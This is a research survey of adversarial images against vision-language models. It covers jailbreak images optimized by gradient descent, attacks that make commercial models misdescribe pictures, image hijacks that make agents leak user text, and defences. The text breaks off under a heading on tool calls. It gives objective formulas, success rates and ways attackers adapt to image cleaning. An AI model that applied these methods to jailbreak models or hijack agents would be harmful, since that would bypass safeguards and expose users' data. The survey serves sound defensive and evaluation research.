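# Adversarial examples and backdoor attacks on multimodal AI models

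## An optimized image that weakens a model's refusals

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and answer in text. Their refusals come mostly from the language model inside them, which developers train to decline harmful requests and then connect to a vision encoder, the part that turns an image into vectors the language model can process alongside words. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tested whether an image could undo this training. They computed a single image, showed it to an open VLM together with a range of harmful requests, and found that the model complied far more often than it did with an ordinary image. Surprisingly, the effect extended to kinds of request that had not been used to compute the image.

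The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker holds the model's weights and can calculate gradients (how a small change to each pixel would change the probability of a given output). The researchers gathered 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole, and looked for the image that made the model most likely to write them:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{x \in \mathcal{B}}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

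Here the $y_i$ are the sentences, $p(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes sentence $i$ when it receives image $x$, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of images the attacker may use. The researchers ran projected gradient descent, a standard method from research on image classifiers. It repeatedly shifts the pixels a little in the direction that raises the probability, then moves any pixel outside the permitted range back into it. The formula contains no written request. The researchers paired requests with the image only when they tested the finished version.

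The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Three versions of the image started from a photograph of a panda, with budgets of 16, 32 and 64 out of 255 brightness levels. A fourth started from random noise and had no limit.

Most of the tests used the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, an open VLM that contains the language model Vicuna. Vicuna had learned its refusals from recorded ChatGPT conversations. The researchers wrote 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each, and judged by hand whether each answer contained the requested content. The table gives the percentage of answers that did.

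| Image shown to MiniGPT-4 | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Budget 16 of 255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Budget 32 of 255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Budget 64 of 255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| No limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

The two middle columns, disinformation and crime, matter most because the 66 sentences covered neither topic. But the top row shows that MiniGPT-4 already carried out about half of the requests in those columns when given an ordinary picture, so the attack weakened safeguards that were already weak. The last column is less reliable, since its figures are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that they come from as few as three requests. The small sample may also explain why the budget of 32 did better than the budget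 of 64 there.

A larger automated test gave a similar result. Qi and colleagues took 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations and counted how often a toxicity classifier flagged what the model wrote next. On MiniGPT-4, the attack raised the share from 34.8 percent to 67.2 percent at a budget of 64. The attack also worked on a version of the VLM LLaVA that contained LLaMA-2-Chat, even though LLaMA-2-Chat had gone through much heavier safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. The toxic share there rose from 9.2 percent to 52.3 percent.

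The researchers took the idea for the method from prompt tuning, in which engineers leave a model's weights alone and optimize the input that comes before the user's text. A handful of examples can be enough to adapt a model to a new task this way. On the researchers' reading, the 66 insulting sentences are examples of a mode in which the model does not refuse, and the image puts the model into that mode, which is why it also weakens refusals about crime. This explanation is plausible and fits the spread of the effect, but the experiments do not isolate it as the cause.

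### Why pixels are easier to attack than words

Qi and colleagues also ran the attack with text. They kept the same objective and the same 66 sentences, and used an algorithm to choose 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of positions an image occupies in MiniGPT-4. The search took about twelve times as much computation as the image attack, and the resulting text still fit the sentences less well than the most tightly limited image did. Compliance with the identity-attack requests rose to 58.5 percent, but compliance with requests about violence and crime fell to 24.0 percent, about half the rate with the ordinary picture.

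Part of the difference is that pixel values are almost continuous. An optimizer can make a pixel slightly brighter and use the gradient to estimate the effect accurately. Words are discrete, so the optimizer has to replace one word with another, and the gradient at the old word is a poor guide to the effect of the new one.

An image also allows far more possible inputs than a short text. By the researchers' count, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can take about $10^{362507}$ different values, while 32 words from a dictionary of ten thousand allow $10^{128}$ combinations.

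Safety training is also a factor because developers did it mostly on text. MiniGPT-4's developers kept its language model, Vicuna, frozen while they attached the vision encoder, so Vicuna's refusal training never included images. An optimized image can produce vectors unlike those of any sentence a person could type. Qi and colleagues concluded that a policy requiring text-based safety training would not by itself protect a multimodal model.

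They qualified the general claim, adding that better search methods for text might narrow the gap. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. They ran two of the best text attacks of the time against Vicuna, giving each attack 30 tokens to work with, and got the model to produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8 percent of attempts. This result could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

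To tell these apart, they built test problems that were known to have solutions. They used GPT-2, an old model small enough for brute force, and tried huge numbers of token sequences until they found some that made it produce a very unlikely next word. Then they asked the attacks to find any sequence with the same effect. The better attack solved 11.1 percent of the problems, and 30.6 percent when it could use ten times as many tokens. Since the attacks missed most solutions known to exist, their failure to find any on Vicuna gives very little information about whether solutions exist there.

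Using images, Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, and succeeded in every attempt with small changes to the starting image. They counted an attack as successful if a chosen toxic string appeared anywhere in the answer, a measure they acknowledged was crude. Still, the result showed that some input vectors can defeat the language model's safety training. The researchers conjectured that a stronger text attack would find such inputs among ordinary tokens too.

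In the same year, Zou and colleagues published GCG, a gradient-guided search for short strings of text, and reported that strings computed on open models also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, meaning that these models answered requests their safety training should have made them refuse. The claim that pixels are easier to attack than words was therefore partly a result of how weak text attacks were in early 2023. For an attacker who cannot see the target's weights, text soon looked easier to attack than images.

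### The failure to transfer

An attacker targeting a closed model has to compute the image on an open substitute, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers. Qi and colleagues had reported some transfer from MiniGPT-4 to other open VLMs, where their image raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2 to 57.5 percent on InstructBLIP and from 9.2 to 17.9 percent on LLaVA. These figures slightly overstate the attack's success because the researchers show only the best of their four images for each pair of models. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP also contain the same language model. And a rise in toxic language is a weaker result than useful help with a harmful request.

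In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimized images on pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers. They used more than 40 open VLMs and had Claude 3 Opus score the answers for being both harmful and helpful. The images always jailbroke the model under attack, even for requests outside the optimization set. Optimization took fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had undergone safety training.

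The image had essentially no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the one it was optimized against. The researchers then optimized one image against eight VLMs at once, a standard way to improve transfer between image classifiers. This image weakened refusals in all eight, but not in any model outside the group.

The researchers found transfer only between nearly identical models. These VLMs had the same vision encoder, the same language model and the same random starting weights in the connector between the two, and differed only in their training data. An image optimized on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with roughly 87.5 percent on the model it was optimized on. An image optimized on a model after one pass through its training data had almost no effect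 on the same model after three passes. When the attacker used eight models closely related to the target, transfer became nearly complete, except to a model whose makers had trained the connector first and the language model afterwards.

That exception suggests that transfer depends heavily on how the picture's vectors enter the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues also conjecture that images give the optimizer too much freedom. Their images had about $10^{2000000}$ possible values, against roughly $10^{100}$ for a GCG string. In a space that large, there is probably always some pattern that exploits the quirks of one particular model, or of eight particular models, and nothing pushes the optimizer toward a weakness that all models share. Consistent with this, breaking eight models took no more steps than breaking one. The large number of pixels that makes the white-box attack so easy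 would then also keep it from transferring. The researchers did not claim that transferable images are impossible, and they noted that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) narrowed down the cause by testing text attacks on the family of open VLMs that had supplied most of Schaeffer's targets. The researchers computed a suffix on two models at a time and tried it on 14 others. Success reached 100 percent in the best cases, though it varied between models and seemed higher when the language models were related. VLMs are therefore not inherently resistant to transfer. The paper's explanation is that text attacks work through the words of the input, a space that all the models share, while an image works more like a direct change to a model's internal representations, which differ between models even when their behaviour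 is similar.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows the conjecture about freedom in trying to make image jailbreaks transfer between models. Its loss rewards any answer with the intended meaning, whatever the wording, and it restricts the images the optimizer may consider, so the attack should depend less on one model's peculiarities. Images altered to change how a model describes a picture, rather than to jailbreak it, do transfer to commercial systems, as the next section shows.

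### Recent evidence

An attacker doesn't need to rely on transfer when a company runs an open model for its customers, because anyone can download the weights and compute the image on an exact copy. *JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025), a study from Florida International University, shows that this kind of attack still works on small open models. The method minimizes the sum of the average squared change to the pixels and a measure of how unlikely the model is to write the target sentences, with no fixed limit on pixel changes. The share of toxic answers rose from 33.7 to 69.2 percent on BLIP-2 and from 28.0 to 66.4 percent on MiniGPT-4. In a separate test with 150 questions about transport, GPT-5 judged 75 percent of BLIP-2's answers harmful, up from 30 percent.

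Images made with Qi's fixed budgets, which the researchers ran for comparison, already brought BLIP-2 to 64.0 percent. The researchers call their own changes imperceptible, but by their measurements these altered the picture more than the 16-level budget did. Structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, was 0.474 for their method and 0.598 for the 16-level budget. Both VLMs date from 2023 and contain the same Vicuna language model. In the university's own account, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, Zimmerman (2026) presents the result as a warning to small businesses that use open models for work like customer service. The warning is fair for a business that still runs a model of this generation, but the experiment provides little evidence about newer models.

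Such a business could clean incoming images. Qi and colleagues tried a method called DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then has an image generator reconstruct it, ideally without the adversarial pattern. It reduced the share of toxic responses for their 64-level image from 67.2 percent to between 29.9 and 39.3 percent, about the same as for an ordinary picture. Surprisingly, it worked less well on the faintest image, where one setting still left 49.8 percent. They expected an attacker who knew about the cleaning to get around some of it, and it does nothing when the attacker runs the model privately.

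In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) tested attacks generated on open models against six commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success rates, as scored by an automated judge, ranged from 8 to 49 percent for the attack family that builds on Qi's idea and from 3 to 85 percent across all five families. The family that builds on Qi's idea changes the wording of the request as well as the image, so its figures do not measure the effect of the image alone. The highest rates came from attacks that place written text inside the image.

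### An adversarial example that is also a jailbreak

The image in Qi's experiment is both an adversarial example, because it was optimized against a trained model, and a jailbreak, because it makes a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The two labels are compatible because the first describes how an input was made and the second describes what it does.

The overlap changes what counts as a good attack. Research on image classifiers usually requires the alteration to be too small to notice, because the attacker has to deceive someone who might see the image. In a jailbreak, the attacker is often the user, who has nobody to deceive and can submit obvious coloured noise. On MiniGPT-4, the image optimized with no limit on the alteration was the strongest in two of the four categories. A small alteration becomes important again when an outsider has to slip the image to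 an honest user. A jailbreak also doesn't need optimization. People were using role-play to get around chatbots' refusals before any of these images existed, and an attacker who can poison the training data can plant a jailbreak in the model's weights.

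## Altered images that commercial models misdescribe

An outsider who slips an altered picture to an honest user can succeed without a jailbreak if the model describes the picture wrongly. Safety training doesn't teach models to refuse in such cases. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs, without access to the models' weights, so that commercial models would describe other photographs instead. The attack worked on 69.6 percent of the pictures with GPT-5.5 and on 82.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.8.

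*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) gives examples from a similar attack. Three commercial models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. A person would still see a panda and a pizza.

### Moving one picture's vectors towards another's

The attacker starts with two pictures. The source is the one to alter, and the target is the one whose description the model should give. The attacker adjusts the source's pixels until its vectors resemble the target's in several open encoders at once, and hopes that the resemblance also holds in the closed model's encoder:

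$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_m\big(f_m(x_s+\delta),\, f_m(x_{tar})\big)$$

Here $x_s$ is the source, $x_{tar}$ the target, $\delta$ the change to the pixels and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget, which Jia and colleagues set at 16 of 255 brightness levels. Each $f_m$ is one of the open encoders, and $D_m$ measures the distance between the vectors it produces for the two pictures. The formula contains no text, unlike the one Qi and colleagues used for their jailbreak image.

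Jia and colleagues used five surrogates. Three were versions of CLIP, a pair of encoders trained so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. The others were InternVL3-1B, a small open VLM, and DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions.

The distance $D_m$ has two parts because the encoder produces one vector for the whole picture and one for each small patch. The first part is one minus the cosine similarity of the two whole-picture vectors, so it shrinks as their directions become closer. For the second part, the researchers group each picture's patch vectors into ten clusters. They use optimal transport, a method for matching two sets so that the paired items are as similar as possible overall, to decide which source cluster should move towards which target cluster. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every cluster, so it might pair a stretch of sky with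 a bicycle wheel if no better match is left. The researchers therefore relax this requirement for clusters that have no good match.

They also optimize at every step over copies of the picture that are darker, brighter or differently tinted, so that the attack doesn't depend on exact pixel values. As the optimization proceeds, they shift weight between the five encoders.

The researchers removed the parts of the method one at a time and tested the attack on six commercial models with 100 pairs of pictures. The full method succeeded in 85.5 percent of cases on average. Success fell to 67.5 percent without the variation in brightness and tint, and to 69.2 percent without cluster matching. Removing the optimal transport refinement or the shifting weights, which account for much of the paper's mathematics, lowered success by only about four and six percentage points, respectively.

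### From Google Bard to the models of 2026

The basic method dates from 2023, when Zhao, Pang and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. They altered images so that their vectors in open encoders such as CLIP matched those of a chosen target, and the altered images also fooled open VLMs including MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, published the same year, Dong, Chen and colleagues tested whether images altered using open models would also fool a commercial product. Bard misdescribed 22 percent of the images. This figure counts any wrong description, which is much easier to cause than a specific one the attacker has chosen.

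In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on six recent closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Neither method made the models give the attacker's chosen description for more than 1 percent of the pictures.

In 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues published M-Attack, which greatly improved on earlier attacks. Their paper's title claims a success rate of over 90 percent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. M-Attack repeatedly takes random crops of the picture, resizes them, and matches them to the target, along with the whole picture. The target's content must therefore appear in many parts of the altered picture and at several scales, which makes the attack less likely to rely on a pattern that works on only one encoder.

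Later attacks mostly refine this local matching. FOA-Attack, an earlier version of Jia's method, introduced the clusters and the optimal transport. M-Attack-V2 aims at finer detail, and MPCAttack combines encoders trained in different ways. Jia and colleagues followed MPCAttack in choosing surrogates, along with PRAF-Attack, a 2026 method that processes the image at progressively changing resolutions. The table gives the success rates they measured, in percent, for every attack on the same 1,000 pairs with the same budget and surrogates.

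| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 28.5 | 53.5 | 30.9 |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0 | 58.1 | 34.0 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 45.4 | 72.3 | 52.5 |
| MPCAttack | 45.3 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Jia and colleagues | 69.6 | 82.2 | 77.6 |

Researchers who run their competitors' methods themselves may not get the best results those methods can achieve. But Yuan and colleagues' results provide an independent check on part of this comparison. They also ran M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and although they used three surrogates where Jia's team used five, all six of their success rates were within three points of Jia's.

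In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer models. The attack succeeded with 61.4 percent of the pictures on GPT-5.6 Sol, 59.6 percent on GPT-5.6 Terra, 55.7 percent on GPT-5.6 Luna, 75.6 percent on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were somewhat harder to fool than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while the Google model was slightly easier to fool than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The lower success rates on the OpenAI and Anthropic models might come from deliberate hardening or from a new encoder that has less in common with the surrogates, but outsiders can't tell which. The August figures may not hold for models released since.

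### What a success rate measures

These percentages include approximate descriptions of the target picture. In Jia's test, the model under attack describes the altered picture and the target in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counts as a success.

A rating of 0.5 is fairly generous. In the scoring instructions in Yuan and colleagues' paper, 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. The judge also shouldn't lower the score for extra information that contradicts nothing, so a description that names both the target and something left over from the source could still pass.

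Two of the studies show how much the results depend on the threshold. The first three rows below are for FRA-Attack, Yuan's own method, and the last two are for VISTA, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method. The figures are percentages of pictures.

| Attack and model | 0.3 or more | 0.5 or more | 0.7 or more | Strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRA-Attack, GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 44.5 | 26.8 | 3.8 (at 0.9) |
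| FRA-Attack, Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 12.1 (at 0.9) |
| FRA-Attack, Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 50.8 | 32.5 | 4.0 (at 0.9) |
| VISTA, GPT-5 | 97.0 | 69.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 (at 0.8) |
| VISTA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 31.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 (at 0.8) |

On Yuan's six closed models, between 3 and 12 percent of the attacks succeed at a threshold of 0.9. That threshold is too strict to give the true success rate, because the top of the scale is reserved for descriptions that are nearly identical in meaning, and two honest descriptions of the same photograph might well score lower. A threshold of 0.7, which requires the same subject and core meaning, seems a fairer strict test. Between 27 and 59 percent of Yuan's attacks pass it.

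Keyword counts also suggest that the models often name some of what is in the target image but miss the rest. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o pick up to three nouns from the target's description, then checked whether they appeared in each model's description of the altered image. At least one noun appeared in 92 percent of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 73 percent with GPT-5.4, but all of them appeared in only 28 and 20 percent, respectively.

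The judge could also be passing descriptions by chance. The failed attacks serve as an accidental control, since they went through the same procedure. In Jia's test, two older methods had average success rates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent across the six commercial models, so the judge almost never accepts unrelated descriptions at a threshold of 0.5. The lower threshold of 0.3, which VISTA's headline figures use, is less reliable. On Google's open model Gemma 3, four older attacks that fail almost everywhere else met that threshold with 54 to 68 percent of the pictures.

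Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked their threshold against human judgments. Three annotators, who didn't know the judge's decisions, looked at 300 descriptions and accepted 77.7 percent as matching the target. The judge accepted 79.3 percent, and its decisions matched the annotators' in 93.7 percent of cases. This is decent evidence that the judge is reliable on those three models, at least for deciding whether a description is broadly about the target.

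The choice of pictures also affects the results. Jia's method averages 85.5 percent across six commercial models on 100 pairs and 75.0 percent on 1,000. The 100 pairs were probably easier, since MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 also did about ten points better on them. This makes it less likely that the gap comes from tuning the method to the smaller set, although the researchers did choose its settings on sets of 100 pairs. The larger test is the one to quote, and the smaller one is useful only for comparing variants with each other.

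Success rates from different papers may not be comparable. In VISTA's tests, M-Attack fools Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 9 percent of the pictures at the 0.3 threshold, but Yuan and colleagues report 77 percent for the same attack, model, threshold and budget. VISTA used eight surrogates and 100 pairs, while Yuan's team used three surrogates and 1,000 pairs, but neither difference obviously explains the 68-point gap. VISTA reports 70 percent for its own attack on this model, which is far above its M-Attack baseline but below Yuan's M-Attack result. Jia's and Yuan's results for M-Attack agree at the 0.5 threshold, so VISTA's baseline is the outlier, and its claimed advantage on Claude needs an independent rerun.

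Success also depends heavily on the budget. On three closed models, FRA-Attack had an average success rate of 4.0 percent with a budget of 4 brightness levels, 28.3 percent with 8, 60.0 percent with 16 and 80.0 percent with 32. VISTA shows a similar pattern, except that at 8 levels the attack already succeeded in 82 percent of cases on GPT-5 (again at the laxer threshold), compared with 5 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

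All of this concerns photographs that a model is asked to describe. Yuan and colleagues say that their method isn't designed for screenshots full of text, and they leave question answering and longer conversations to future work. In an attack on a shopping agent, misreading the image must also change what the model does.

### Why false descriptions transfer

Using several surrogates at once works much better for false descriptions than it did for the jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues, where it helped little. When Yuan and colleagues computed their attack on a single CLIP encoder, it succeeded with 6 percent of the pictures on GPT-5.4, 23 percent on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. With three encoders, the average was 60 percent. Apparently, a change that has to work on three encoders relies less on the quirks of any one of them and more on features that models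 share.

A plausible conjecture is that encoders trained on large collections of photographs arrange the contents of those photographs in similar ways, because dogs resemble other dogs more than they resemble pizzas whichever encoder is used. If so, a picture whose vectors have moved towards "dog" in several encoders has probably acquired a faint pattern that most encoders associate with dogs. A jailbreak has no such shared target, because no class of photographs stands for "comply with this harmful request". The optimizer has to find vectors that happen to jailbreak a particular language model through a particular connector. This would also explain why Schaeffer's images transferred only between nearly identical models.

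The account fits the argument in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks carry over when they work in a space the models share. But attacks on descriptions change a model's internal representations just as image jailbreaks do, so the account must also assume that encoders are much more alike in how they represent the contents of pictures than whole VLMs are in what makes them comply.

Some evidence suggests that the attack takes effect in the encoder, before the language model starts to reason. Yuan and colleagues tested three closed models and found that turning on extended reasoning changed the attack's success rate by no more than three percentage points. The rate fell from 76.8 to 74.0 percent on Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 44.5 to 46.1 percent on GPT-5.4. If the encoder turns an image of a panda into vectors that represent a dog, longer reasoning won't recover the panda.

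Researchers disagree about how much the models share. Yuan's team assumes that models have a common "visual focus", carried by fine differences between neighbouring patches, and designed FRA-Attack to match those differences. The attack also filters the fastest-changing patterns out of the gradient, which the team believes are specific to the surrogate. The evidence for this is modest, since removing the filter lowered success by about four to six points on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but raised it slightly on Gemini 3 Flash.

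Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy start from the opposite premise, that encoders attend to different regions of the same picture. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of the source picture with grey patches, asks a model what the picture shows, and concentrates its changes where the patches affect the answers most. One version queries the target model, 121 times per picture, and the other queries the open model Qwen3-VL instead. The second version did only four to six points worse on the three commercial models, so an attacker can apply much of what they learn from one model to others. This arguably supports Yuan's premise better than VISTA's own.

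Jia and colleagues offer a theorem on a narrower question. It assumes that the surrogates can correctly match clusters between the two pictures, and that moving matching clusters together also moves the closed model in the desired direction. If so, a step guided by optimal transport beats a step that matches all clusters equally. The researchers say the proof doesn't establish whether these conditions hold for any particular closed model. Because the proof assumes some agreement between the surrogates and the closed model, it also can't explain where that agreement comes from.

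A simpler explanation is that the goal is easier. Any description of a dog counts as a success, and the model has not been trained to avoid giving one. The two lines of research also differ in method. The jailbreak images came from optimizing a written answer through whole VLMs, while the false descriptions came from matching pictures in encoders alone. Using whole VLMs to optimize images for a harmless false caption would help to separate these explanations. If those images also failed to transfer, the cause would be the method rather than the goal.

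### Cleaning the picture first

Jia and colleagues also tested six ways of cleaning a picture before the model receives it, using 100 pairs and the six commercial models. The table gives their attack's average success rate in percent.

| Treatment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression | 80.3 |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8 |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7 |
| ComDefend (learned compression) | 61.8 |
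| Median filter | 60.5 |
| DISCO (learned reconstruction) | 58.7 |

DISCO, a neural network designed to rebuild the clean picture from the altered one, did best, but hardly better than the median filter, which simply replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. More than half of the attacks still succeeded against each defence.

In the other two studies, JPEG compression did little to stop the attacks, and smoothing did more. FRA-Attack's success rate on three closed models averaged about 60 percent, with or without JPEG compression. After a light blur, the average fell to 18 percent, and the rate on GPT-5.4 was only 3 percent. Yuan and colleagues argue that their filter pushes the attack towards coarse patterns, which compression leaves alone. That is hard to reconcile with the blur result, because blurring also spares coarse patterns yet removed most of the effect. With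 VISTA, averaging neighbouring pixels cut success on GPT-5 from 94 to 56 percent at the 0.3 threshold, while JPEG compression changed it by at most four points. The VISTA test used only 50 pictures.

A light blur also removes detail from unaltered images, such as small print on a label. The success rates don't measure that loss, so these results make the blur look like an effective defense with little downside.

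Companies resize and compress the pictures that users upload, in ways they don't disclose. To test whether this processing interferes with their attack, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 of their altered pictures by hand through the public websites of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and report that it succeeded in 92 percent of cases. The same version of the attack averaged 79.3 percent in their main test, so the 100 pictures were probably not chosen at random. Still, the test shows that the websites' processing doesn't reliably remove the pattern.

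A more basic problem with all these figures is that the researchers computed the pictures without accounting for the cleaning they applied afterwards. A real attacker who suspects that the pictures will be blurred can include a blur in the optimization, much as Jia's team included changes of brightness. If the cleaning step has no usable gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation while computing the change.

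In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers. By adapting their attacks to each one, they defeated six completely and a seventh in part. The success rates after cleaning are therefore better read as what an attacker would achieve without adapting to the defence. A filter that stops 40 percent of such attacks may stop far fewer once attackers know about it.

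### Training the encoder to resist

The alternative is to change the encoder itself. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right output anyway. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues applied this to CLIP in *Robust CLIP* (2024), with a method called FARE. Its objective has two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i) - f_{orig}(x_i) \big\|_2^2$$

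For each training image $x_i$, the inner part simulates an attack by searching for the small change $\delta_i$ that moves the new encoder's vector as far as possible from the vector that the original encoder $f_{orig}$ gives to the clean image. The outer part then adjusts the new encoder's weights $\theta$ to make this worst-case distance small. The method needs no labels or captions, because the original encoder's vectors serve as the training targets. The new encoder's vectors also stay close to the original ones, so a developer can put the encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model. The researchers reported that with the robust encoder in LLaVA, manipulated pictures from a third party no longer produced the attacker's chosen output at the budgets they tested.

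The protection lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The encoder has to give almost the same vector to every picture within the budget, but some differences of that size carry real information, such as a fine texture or a faint edge. A larger training budget therefore makes the encoder more robust but blurs more of these distinctions. FARE came in two versions, for 2 and 4 brightness levels, and the 4-level version lost more accuracy.

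Two projects from 2025 try to reduce this trade-off with more data. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues train a CLIP model adversarially from the start on image-caption pairs from the web, and attack the model again while it learns to follow instructions about images. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues connect a language model to large image encoders that have already been adversarially trained. Both approaches need far more computing power than fine-tuning an existing CLIP encoder, partly because every training step includes an attack.

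FARE's training budgets limit its use against the attacks in this section. The larger of its two budgets allows changes of 4 levels per pixel, while Jia and colleagues change pixels by up to 16. At 4 levels, FRA-Attack succeeded with only 4 percent of the pictures on closed models, even though those models had no such protection as far as outsiders know. FARE is therefore most useful where the attacker has the weights and can do damage with very small changes, as with an open model that a business runs itself. Its value against transfer attacks at 16 levels is harder to judge.

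A fair test would have to compute the altered images on the robust encoder itself, or on surrogates trained similarly. Images computed on ordinary CLIP exploit patterns that adversarial training was meant to remove, so a robust encoder could resist them easily and still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

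## Images that redirect an AI agent or make it leak data

A wrong answer about an image does more damage when a program acts on that answer. An AI agent is a model that is connected to tools, such as a browser or an email account, and carries out tasks over several steps. It reads material from strangers, often holds private information about its user, and can act in the user's name. An attacker who controls one image can try to make the agent take an action the attacker has chosen or send out information it holds.

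### Control and disclosure from one optimization

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, showed that the same optimization can produce both harms. They looked for an image that would make a VLM behave in a chosen way whatever the user typed alongside it:

$$\hat{x} = \underset{x}{\arg\min} \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, c),\, B(c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the user's text, $M(x,c)$ is the model's prediction of its answer, and $B(c)$ is the answer the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives each successive word of that answer a high probability. The set $C$ contained 52,000 ordinary instructions from a public dataset, so that the image wouldn't depend on any one request. The researchers solved the problem with projected gradient descent, as Qi and colleagues did for their jailbreak image.

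Only $B$ in the formula depends on the attacker's goal. If $B(c)$ is the same sentence for every $c$, the image makes the model output that sentence, such as an invitation to download something from the attacker's website. If $B(c)$ is a command to send an email with $c$ copied into the body, the image makes the model leak what the user wrote. If each $c$ is a harmful request and $B(c)$ is the opening of a compliant reply, the image jailbreaks the model.

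The researchers attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA and tested the images on 1,000 new instructions. The fixed-sentence attack succeeded only if the model's output matched the sentence exactly, and the email attack only if the command was well formed and contained all of the user's text. The table gives success rates in percent. A moving patch could appear anywhere in the picture.

| What the attacker could change | Fixed sentence | Copy of the user's text |
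|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 2 of 255 levels | 0 | 0 |
| Whole image, 4 of 255 levels | 94 | 80 |
| Whole image, 16 of 255 levels | 99 | 90 |
| Fixed patch, 7% of the image | 95 | 4 |
| Fixed patch, about 20% of the image | 100 | 92 |
| Moving patch, 51% of the image | 98 | 0 |
| Moving patch, about 80% of the image | 99 | 36 |

Disclosure is harder, probably because the model has to copy text that changes with every request. The gap is widest for the small fixed patch and the moving patches. The test was easier than a real theft because the private data were short instructions, the assistant was hypothetical, and the researchers judged only the text of the command. This kind of leak exposes what the model is reading at the time. A later section covers the recovery of memorized training data, which is a separate problem.

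Some behaviours are hard to specify through examples of the desired output. To make LLaVA answer as if a famous landmark had moved to another city, the researchers gave it a written instruction to that effect and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word. They then optimized an image to reproduce those probabilities without the instruction. With no limit on changes to the image, 85 percent of the answers to 20 test questions fitted the false claim, but only 10 percent did when changes were limited to 16 levels. Replacing a written instruction with a faint pattern seems much harder than forcing a fixed sentence.

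*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) extends the approach by using one attack method to manipulate answers, jailbreak models, breach privacy and cause denial of service, among other aims.

The attack shares the main weakness of jailbreak images, which is poor transfer to other models. An image computed on either LLaVA or BLIP-2 never worked on the other. An image computed on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded in 99.8 percent of cases on LLaVA and 80.6 percent on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

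### Tool calls behind an ordinary answer

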